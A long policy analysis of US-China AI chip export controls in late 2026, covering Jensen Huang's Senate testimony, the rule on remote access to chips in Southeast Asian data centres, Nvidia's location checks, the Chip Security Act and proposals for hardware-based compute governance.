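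Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December was largely the same as his House remarks, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). He conceded that he had not understood Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough until recently. Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) reports that he also told the senators that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's job is to "comply fully".

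The committee's leaders wanted tighter controls. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, that door had to be "slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, said Nvidia had sold China nearly a million advanced chips (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If she was counting the chips in the licences the House committee had published, her figure included AMD's chips, and most of the chips had not been delivered.

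Other critics doubt that China can be kept dependent on American chips. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that China would develop its own chip industry "one way or another", and that American chips would only help it during the many years this would take. Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, called the idea of lasting dependence on the H200 "a delusion" in Free Malaysia Today's *Trump's green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025). Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia would profit from the sales and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers.

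### What the sales record supports

Huang is right that Chinese developers still want to use CUDA. Their orders for H200s and RTX cards show this, as does DeepSeek's apparent reliance on Nvidia for pre-training. But this dependence gives Washington leverage only if the United States might cut off supply, and a company that expects a cutoff will prepare an alternative. After the H20 ban, every large Chinese developer had a good reason to keep a working Ascend version of its software, however much it preferred Nvidia, and DeepSeek made sure that V4 ran on both Nvidia and Ascend chips.

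Huang's claim that sales would slow Huawei is weaker in the short term. Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, and a memory shortage limits its output, so a few hundred thousand H200s would have displaced almost none of its sales in 2026. They might have slowed improvements to CANN, because fewer developers would have been finding and fixing its faults. Competition from Nvidia would hurt Huawei more in a few years, when Chinese factories can make more memory. Chinese officials seem to share this view, since ServerNews reports that they hesitated over the H200 because they feared it would hold back the domestic industry. That supports Huang's reasoning, but it also means that Beijing is unlikely to let Nvidia compete freely.

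The critics' point about computing power is easier to check. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, and AMD's comparable chip counts as slightly more. So the 879,868 chips that Washington approved in six months would have provided at least as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from all the chips Huawei makes in 2026. Even 200,000 would have provided nearly a quarter as much.

Beijing's rules would also have directed the H200s to training, where China most needs their computing power, and reserved inference for domestic chips. That could fill the biggest gap in the Chinese stack while protecting Huawei where it is already competitive. Because training is where the need is greatest, even small deliveries matter. Several companies each received 10,000 H200s, and each of these batches could repeat the pre-training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro in about five weeks if the chips ran at 34 per cent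 of their peak 16-bit speed.

The critics are also right that Beijing has pursued self-sufficiency even when Washington offered chips. But this evidence dates from after 2022, when the Chinese government already had reason to think American supply was unreliable. Before the controls, Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the market, by Huang's account, and Beijing had not stopped companies from buying its chips. Uninterrupted sales might have kept China dependent for longer. Resuming sales in 2025 was a different policy, because the interruption had already changed what Beijing wanted.

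If only the United States ended its controls, the split would probably survive, with Chinese companies using Nvidia chips mostly for training and Chinese chips for inference. If Beijing lifted its limits too, these companies would probably buy very large numbers of Nvidia chips, at least until Huawei could meet demand. They would still have reason to keep using some of Huawei's Ascend chips, because either government could stop the trade again at short notice.

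## Data centres in Southeast Asia: rented Nvidia chips and Huawei's attempts to export

Chinese developers could use Nvidia's best chips without importing them by renting them in other countries. This appeared to be legal until November 2026, and it let companies such as Moonshot AI train on the American stack while the American and Chinese governments argued over chip sales. The United States has now restricted the practice, which pushes Chinese developers towards Chinese chips and may also push their training into data centres where no foreign regulator can ask who is training which models.

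### Training on rented chips

A cloud company buys the chips, installs them in a country such as Malaysia, and keeps control of them. A Chinese customer sends its code and data to the site, runs the job remotely and downloads the trained model weights. As WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains, the customer gets computing power but never receives a chip, software or technology. The Commerce Department had therefore advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its export rules.

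In October 2023 the US Commerce Department barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The department did not expressly say whether this covered chips that a Chinese company only rented, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips. Some of those chips were probably smuggled into China, although Chinese companies had less reason to smuggle chips if they could rent them openly.

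Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that ByteDance was a top cloud customer of both Oracle and Google. He said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and he thought much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

Renting also let developers keep their CUDA kernels and avoid the trouble that DeepSeek reportedly had with R2. This suited Beijing to some extent, which had told buyers of licensed H200s to keep most of the chips outside the mainland. Figures for chip sales inside China therefore overstate how far the two stacks had separated by 2026, at least for training.

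### The limit on rented computing power

The Commerce Department released an interim final rule on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million aggregate TPP, the total processing performance of all the chips those companies can use.

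An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 H100s

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) rounds this to 750 H100s or H200s. The limit allows fewer of the newer chips. Calculated at the B300's peak 4-bit speed, it allows about 220 B300s, or roughly three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

A cluster of that size is of little use for pre-training a frontier model. 758 H100s running at 34 per cent of peak 16-bit speed would need more than 14 months to repeat the pre-training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. They would be enough to run experiments, fine-tune smaller models or serve a modest number of users.

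An operator can't get around the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several linked data centres, because the bureau adds their capacity together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads. Unlinked sites apparently count separately. This is of little help to a Chinese company for pre-training, but the company could still run copies of a finished model at many unlinked sites.

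### Customer checks and exemptions

A chip seller must find out who the data centre's customers are before shipping. It must ask how the operator checks its customers and whether anyone in China or another restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the operator cannot or will not answer, the bureau will presume that the seller knew about the restricted use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

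An intermediary, such as a Singaporean company that rents chips and trains a model for a Chinese client, needs the same scrutiny as the client would. Washington had already tried a version of this with the H200. According to the January 2026 notice in the Federal Register, Chinese buyers had to screen for unauthorised remote users as a condition of their licences.

The obligation continues after delivery. An operator that installs chips for local customers and later rents more than the limit to a Chinese company needs a licence for the change. Operators already above the limit when the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. The bureau will decide applications case by case and has not committed to refusing them.

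Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shop or social network shows its users, are exempt because the bureau does not consider them the same threat. ByteDance and Alibaba depend on such systems, but a cluster that also trains chatbots would not qualify, because the definition Holland & Knight quotes requires the software to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommendations.

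The second main change adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list of countries where advanced chips can't be sent without an American licence. The list already had about 40 countries, according to Legal 500, and the bureau added these five because it saw a high risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt in the five countries if the exporter reports each month what it shipped, to whom, how many chips and their TPP. The exemption doesn't cover renting to Chinese customers, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still has to observe the 12 million limit. The bureau also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

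### Foreign foundries

The same rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use factories outside China. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced processors are AI chips requiring a licence, unless they can show otherwise. The bureau removed two ways of rebutting that presumption for designers from China, the five newly listed countries and many others. Most of those designers now need the bureau's approval.

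TSMC responded quickly, suspending some advanced orders from Chinese designers and steering the designers towards its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are more than a decade old, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. These designers will have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's limited capacity. The rule therefore pushes Chinese companies off the shared supply chain both as renters of Nvidia chips and as designers of their own.

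### The dispute over what was already illegal

The bureau also claims some of this business was never legal. Holland & Knight quotes the bureau's view that the 2023 wording already covered chips in a data centre where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke this rule to report themselves.

Many operators will probably resist, because the claim fits badly with the department's earlier advice. WilmerHale points out that the department had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress to control rented computing. A court could therefore find that the department has exceeded its powers. The rule could also change, since the department is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

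### Nvidia's 51 per cent condition

Nvidia had begun tightening its own sales before the rule appeared. *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company more than halved the number of Asian customers allowed to buy its AI chips and vetted buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan more closely.

On 3 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had set a further condition, telling cloud companies to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese customers. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026) adds that Nvidia's sales staff gave the instruction orally and that it applied worldwide, but only to new contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. Accounts differ on whether the threshold applied to services, as in Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, or to revenue, as in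 Udinmwen's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026).

Nvidia's percentage condition and the government's fixed limit affect large and small providers differently. If a provider with 100,000 H100s measured its business by computing power, Nvidia's condition would let it rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, about 65 times the government's limit. A provider with 1,000 could rent out only 490, which the government would allow without a licence. The condition would mainly have hurt small data centres built for a single Chinese client. For large data centres, the government's limit has mattered more since 19 November.

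Nvidia may have gone further since then. It has told partners to stop supplying servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Financial Times report relayed by GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026).

### The first effects on Chinese developers

Moonshot looks most exposed, because it rents its training compute and prefers foreign providers. It has released a major model every six months since July 2025. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its foreign capacity, according to Reuters reporting in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could then slip to mid-2027. The company has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia. It is looking for capacity in Europe, where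 the same limit applies, and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors.

Z.ai's delay is weaker evidence of the rule's impact, because its GLM-5.5 model was running late before the rule took effect. The company had hoped to release the model, which has about 3 trillion weights, by the end of 2026, and may now miss the first quarter of 2027. One of Reuters' sources attributed the earlier delay partly to better defences against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been blocking distillation. Losing the rented chips would delay the model further.

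The largest companies have more money but face the same shortage. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. According to The Straits Times, it is considering moving up to half of its budget for renting and buying Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba plans to spend more on chips from its T-Head unit. ByteDance plans to spend more on chips it designs itself and to keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon. None of the three has settled on an amount, because they don't yet know how strictly Washington will enforce the rule.

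Money alone won't replace the rented chips, because Huawei's supply is limited. At $20,000 each, a price Huawei has since raised, half of 30 billion yuan would buy about 110,000 Ascend 950DTs, roughly a third of the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek already wants half of that year's output. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Some of the budget may also go unspent. Tencent expects its total spending to fall in 2027, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres.

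These reports rely on unnamed sources, cover only the first weeks, and come from companies that want Washington to ease the restriction. But the companies' behaviour is consistent with their complaints. They shifted their budgets to Chinese chips after they risked losing access to Nvidia's, and Moonshot first responded by looking for Nvidia chips in another region. For training, then, the American restriction is still a large part of the reason the stacks are separate.

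### What a cloud operator can see

Renting gave somebody outside China a view of Chinese training. A cloud operator knows who signed the contract, who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. From this alone it can estimate the size of a large job:

most operations possible = number of chips × peak speed × time

A customer that rented 10,000 H100s for 33 days could perform at most 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations with 16-bit numbers. At 34 per cent efficiency, the total would be just under 10²⁵, about as many as V4-Pro's pre-training took. The operator could tell that this might be a frontier training run without reading the customer's code or data. It could report the run to a regulator, and disconnect the customer if the regulator ordered it to.

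The bill does not prove that the customer trained a model, since running a popular chatbot can take as many chips. A customer could also split a project among several operators, none of which would see its full size. Even so, a government looking for large training runs abroad could start with a few companies, all of which need American chips and have reason to cooperate.

Training on Ascend chips in China removes that route. Chinese cloud companies can see everything a Malaysian operator can, but they report to Beijing. If Moonshot trains Kimi K4 on a domestic cluster, foreign governments will probably learn its size only from what Moonshot publishes, intelligence work or an agreement with China. DeepSeek's silence about the chips used for V4 suggests that a company may choose to disclose little.

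However, governments hardly used this channel for safety. Under the November rule, operators have to find out who owns a customer, but they don't have to ask whether its model could help someone make a weapon or whether anyone has tested it. The monthly reports for the five countries list chips and buyers but not training runs. The 12 million limit applies to both running and training models, and an American company can train any model in Malaysia without exceeding it.

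In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the executive order behind this part of the proposal a year later. So the rule closes off a possible channel for safety oversight that was not yet working.

Operators are only now being made to collect the ownership records that a safety regulator would want, just as their Chinese customers have a new reason to leave or to hide behind intermediaries. The department could keep track of some of these customers through its licences, by approving a large training run abroad on condition that the operator reported its size and the developer shared its safety tests. Critics of chip sales would object, correctly, that this helps Chinese companies build better models. The department would have to weigh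 that help against the value of information about the models.

### Competing exports

Huawei wants to supply data centres that can no longer get American chips, but so far it has had few chips to sell. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026 to run DeepSeek's models. Her office withdrew the statement within a day, Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia, and the trade ministry described the project as a private one. That summer Huawei also offered its older 910B chips to possible customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but only in the low thousands. In Egypt it has started with a cloud region, opened in Cairo in 2024, which lets it sell computing and models to local customers without first persuading them to buy its chips.

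The United States has also tried to discourage buyers. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips, even outside China, could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. A Malaysian company that bought Ascends to avoid American licensing could therefore still face American penalties. But Huawei's limited output is the more serious obstacle for now, since it does not meet demand even in China.

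Washington's other response is to help American companies sell a complete stack abroad. An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a package of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with loans and diplomatic help. If a country buys one, its developers will learn CUDA or another American system. American companies will also run much of the infrastructure, which would preserve the kind of access to customer records described above.

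The November rule partly works against this programme. The bureau says in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that it still wants the world to adopt American technology. But a Thai or Brazilian company must now wait for a licence to buy American chips. In its reply to the reports about the 51 per cent condition, Nvidia warned that if the world's clouds rely on foreign chips, their models and applications will be foreign too. Huawei's shortage weakens that argument for the next year or two, but the argument will become stronger if Chinese factories produce enough memory for Huawei to export in quantity.

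Since 2020 China has also required licences to export certain AI technologies, including the recommendation algorithms that the United States has now exempted from its limit on rented chips. Licensing lets the Chinese government decide which parts of a Chinese stack go abroad and on what terms. A country that bought from Huawei to escape American conditions could therefore still have to accept conditions set by China.

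### Malaysia's plan to count chips and power

A host country can oversee its data centres regardless of who made the chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. The plan is at an early stage, but unlike the American rule, it could cover both Nvidia and Huawei hardware.

Import records show how many chips a site should have, and power use shows roughly how many are running, so the two figures would be more useful together. An operator that declared 5,000 H100s but drew enough electricity for 20,000 would need to explain the difference. So would one that imported 20,000 and used hardly any power, since the chips might have gone on to China.

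Electricity use is a much better indicator of large clusters than of small ones. The American limit allows 758 H100s, which draw only about one megawatt and would be hard to notice in a country with gigawatts of data centres. An inspector would also have to know the make of chip, because an Ascend site may have only a quarter to half the computing power of an Nvidia site that uses the same amount of electricity.

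Malaysia may mainly want to reassure Washington, which has threatened to punish countries that tolerate evasion. The same records would still help a safety regulator find large clusters, but they would not show what the clusters were used to train. The regulator could learn that only if Malaysia also required operators to report their biggest customers and computing jobs. Malaysia could require this under its own law, even if all the chips came from Huawei.

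## Nvidia's location checks: oversight built into one company's chips

Malaysia's import and power records could cover any maker's chips. The United States is also pursuing a method that depends on the maker, in which the chip helps prove where it is. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use these checks, and Congress is close to passing an anti-smuggling law that could extend them to other American AI chips sold abroad. The checks can help catch smugglers, but they don't show what a chip is computing, and they don't cover Huawei's chips.

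### How a chip proves where it is

A location check needs a secret key stored in the chip and a trusted server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server uses the matching public key to confirm which chip replied.

The server also times the exchange. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and it has to go both ways:

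greatest possible distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

Suppose a cloud company says its chips are in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the server is in Singapore. If a chip replies within 5 milliseconds, it can be at most 200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 kilometres away. Even if the signal travelled at the full speed of light, the limit would be 750 kilometres. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or anywhere further north in China.

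A slow reply proves much less. If the delay is 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, a range that includes much of southern China, but it could also be in Johor on a busy network. A slow reply, or no reply, only gives officials a reason to look further.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, concludes in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that locating chips by timing is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. It is precise enough for export controls, which mainly depend on which country a chip is in. The institute also expects a software-only version to be fairly cheap. Developers have already demonstrated such checks on H100s, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026).

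Researchers at Georgetown University compared timing with four other approaches, including video inspections and inventory software. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, explained the results to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Only timing and physical inspections met all of the team's criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. Feldgoise still wants inspectors to follow up suspicious results, because timing has serious limitations.

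The check depends on the key staying secret. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that somebody with physical access to a chip might extract the key. They are trying instead to identify chips by small differences in the hardware, but have tested this only on a small scale.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's location check is part of Fleet Intelligence, a program that data-centre operators use to monitor the performance and inventory of their chips. Installation was optional when Nvidia introduced the program in December 2025. Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed the program could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it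 would help against smuggling.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the program. These companies will use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

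Nvidia said the program already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is far fewer than the millions of chips Nvidia ships each year. It is also fewer than the number of advanced AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, which one estimate cited by Tavenner puts at more than 450,000. The new requirement should increase coverage, but it appears to leave out general cloud companies and businesses that run their own chips.

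Nvidia can impose such a condition without a law because its customers have few other places to buy. But it profits from the sales it is supposed to police. Infobae reports that in October 2026 Nvidia called the known diversion of American chips insignificant. By November, one of its customers, the Singaporean company Megaspeed, was under criminal investigation in the United States for alleged smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. Government audits would provide some check on Nvidia's account if the auditors can see the underlying records.

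### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to the bill record in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro on charges of diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)).

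The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the act becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip, but it doesn't have to be built into the chip. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists on-site audits, certification by an American company that controls the chips, timed location checks, and other methods that the department approves.

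The act's effect will therefore depend heavily on what the department accepts. If it settled for inventory software, it would be relying on a method that the Georgetown team judged too insecure. Rehman (2026), who admits to having no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that audits would only have to be "periodic". The act doesn't require surprise visits like those nuclear inspectors make.

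The chip industry opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could meet them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes Foster's account more believable, because the company is requiring customers to use location checks.

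The act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed to include it in the final version of the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress still had to vote on the bill. The Trump administration had discussed the act with lawmakers in November without endorsing it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). If the act passes with the committee's deadline, the requirement may not take effect until the end of 2027.

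It would cover little as a safety measure, because it applies only to chips sent abroad and most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Most of the data centres where American companies train their largest models would be exempt.

### From locating chips to controlling them

The act would help officials find a smuggled chip but not switch it off. In 2025 Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. He now intends to propose operating licences in 2027, which each advanced processor would have to check before going online.

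*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (Center for a New American Security, 2024) describes a version called offline licensing. The chip counts its operations and slows down or stops when it has used up its licence. A licence for 10²¹ 16-bit operations would last an H100 about 12 days at peak speed. DeepSeek's pre-training of V4-Pro would have used roughly 9,700 such licences. The issuing authority could refuse to grant enough licences for a run of that size, but the number of licences used, like a cloud bill, would not show whether the chips were used for training or inference.

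The same paper suggests limiting how many chips can exchange data at high speed. This would make an exported chip much less useful for training frontier models while leaving it usable in small clusters.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most ambitious design. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that could read all the data and instructions going in and out. The second processor could confirm, for example, that a training run stayed below an agreed size, without revealing the model. It could also enforce rules, such as halting a large run until the model had passed a safety test. The chip's owner or a group of states could set these rules. Tampering with the enclosure would cause it to erase its keys.

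| Mechanism | What it does | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|
| Timed location check | Limits how far a chip can be from a server | In use in Nvidia's software |
| Limit on fast connections | Caps the size of a training cluster | Needs research and testing |
| Offline licensing | Stops a chip when its licence runs out | Related features exist, but secure metering needs years of work |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Check or enforce rules that can be updated | A design with several unsolved technical problems |

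Ansari describes a licensing scheme that would add 10,000 small security blocks to a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would have at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion, so space on the chip is not the main obstacle. The H100 already has counters that record how many operations it performs, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner determined to mislead a regulator could defeat them.

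Securing a chip against its owner is hard, and CNAS notes that chipmakers don't usually design commercial security features to resist a well-funded attacker who has the chip in hand. Ansari thinks a lower standard would be enough: inspectors should be able to tell if somebody has tampered with a chip, as international nuclear inspectors do with their seals. Even so, he cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure metering, and that it would take another 4 years to spread widely. If work had started in 2026, secure metering would become widespread in the early 2030s, when Huawei could be supplying many more data centres than it does now.

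### The dispute over backdoors in the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Washington had just allowed the company to sell again. In its notice, the regulator cited American lawmakers' demands for tracking functions and said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. The notice included no technical findings from an H20.

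Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Nvidia argued that hackers would find and use any such feature. Its denial is not proof, and a company can hardly prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has no hidden function.

The suspicion had some basis. Foster had said publicly that much of the technology for tracking was already in Nvidia's chips. In August Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips that they thought smugglers might divert (Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025)). Some of the devices were in the packaging and others were inside the servers (Garattoni, *EUA incluem rastreador espião em servidores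 de IA, diz agência*). They were separate from the chips, so they did not support the claim about the H20, but they made it easier to believe. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua called the American measures the reflexes of a "surveillance empire".

Beijing's later decisions suggest that it had not found a backdoor. In 2026 it approved limited imports of the H200, a chip of the same generation as the H20, and reportedly wanted Chinese companies to use it for training. If it had found a backdoor in the H20, it probably would not have let its largest AI developers train on such a similar chip. The accusation also suited Beijing's aim of moving buyers to Huawei.

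Location checks don't require a backdoor. Software experts told Reuters that a chip can verify its location without weakening its security, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* notes that the Act states it doesn't require kill switches or functions that disable a chip outside a permitted area. But that clause would not bind a later Congress, and Foster's next bill would require licences that could disable a chip.

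### Would mandatory checks drive buyers away?

Opponents of the act argue that it would speed up the split by giving customers a reason to avoid American chips. As evidence, a former congressman cites a law he voted for in 1998, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles (Townhall, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026). Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of the American rules.

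The comparison is weaker for chips, at least for now. Satellite buyers could turn to foreign manufacturers, but a Malaysian cloud company that rejects Nvidia will struggle to get many Ascend chips. The 1998 law also restricted sales, whereas a location check adds a condition to sales that Washington already allows. The check is a fairly small burden on an honest customer, probably smaller than the licences that Malaysia and four other countries have needed since November.

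Chinese buyers don't seem to mind the location checks very much either. They placed huge orders for H200s in December 2025, months after their own regulator had raised the alarm about the H20 and in the same month that Nvidia's location software became public. Beijing seems more concerned, but dropping the location requirement would be unlikely to change its drive to replace American chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that even the offer of H200s did not appear to change that drive.

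Supporters argue the opposite, that location checks could slow the split. CAIS Action Fund argues that if officials could see where chips went, they could approve more exports, and fewer countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. CNAS made a similar case in 2024. The argument depends on Washington loosening its licensing in return, but the Commerce Department tightened it in November 2026.

An off switch under American control would be much more likely to drive buyers away. An export ban leaves a country with the chips it already has, but if those chips need a licence to run, it could lose the use of them too. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that unpredictable American policy already gives allies reason to be careful about relying on AI systems they don't control. Operating licences would make that reliance much riskier, and even friendly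 governments might pay more for slower chips to avoid it.

### What it would take to check Ascend chips

The method is not specific to Nvidia. Huawei could give each Ascend chip a key and write software to sign challenges, and it could add a meter or a licence check to a future design. The enclosure that Petrie and colleagues propose would go around the chip, so the same open design could in principle fit both Chinese and American processors.

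Reaching agreement would be harder than the engineering. Huawei would have to make the changes, Beijing would have to require or at least permit them, and other governments would have to trust the result. If Huawei installs the keys and a Chinese agency runs the servers, a signed reply gives Washington little more than Huawei's word, just as Fleet Intelligence gives Beijing little more than Nvidia's. The timing check also needs a trusted server near each site, which for most Chinese data centres means a server inside China. Petrie and colleagues propose that all sides monitor the supply chain for the enclosures and their processors, which would require inspectors in Chinese factories as well as American and Taiwanese ones.

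I don't know how far Beijing or Huawei has considered such functions. In 2025, China objected to tracking and shutdown functions that Americans might control, which doesn't show whether Beijing would accept functions under its own or shared control. Beijing may want its own location checks once Huawei exports chips in large numbers, since China already requires licenses to export some AI technologies.

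A host country could also be the first to ask for location checks. Malaysia could require every imported AI chip, whether from Nvidia or Huawei, to respond to a server run by Malaysia's own regulator. A small buyer would have little leverage over either company while chips are scarce, but several countries making the same demand would have more, particularly over Huawei, which is still trying to win its first large foreign customers.

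## Chip registers and compute thresholds: counting computing power across two supply chains

Location checks only cover chips whose makers take part. A regulator or treaty partner who wants to know how much computing power exists, and where, also has to count Huawei's Ascend chips. Outside observers can find large data centres regardless of who made the chips, and legal limits on training computation apply to any hardware. Counting new chips at the factory suffers most from the split, because the second set of factories is in China and only Beijing can let inspectors in.

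### Three sub-problems

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that wherever somebody has enough computing power to break an agreement, that computing power must be under supervision. They divide the work into three sub-problems, and a second supply chain affects each differently:

| Sub-problem | Test of success | Effect of a second supply chain |
|---|---|---|
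| Preventing escape from the control regime | No monitored data centre breaks the agreement | Inspectors have more kinds of chip to check |
| Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition | Every relevant new chip goes to a monitored data centre | Inspectors need access to Chinese factories |
| Detecting hidden capacity | No cluster above the agreed size is unknown | Satellites work as before, but sales records are poorer |

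Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that most attention went to supervising known data centres. They think detection will fail first if better algorithms reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs, because small clusters are much harder to find than large ones.

Inspectors only have to search for hidden chips once, when the agreement begins, if they track every new chip from the factory. But if they don't count the output of SMIC, China's main maker of advanced processor dies, they have to keep searching for as long as the agreement lasts.

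Koopmanschap and Barten consider factory tracking feasible today, but they assess only the technology. They do not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is the main difficulty once each country has its own supply chain.

### Following chips from the factory

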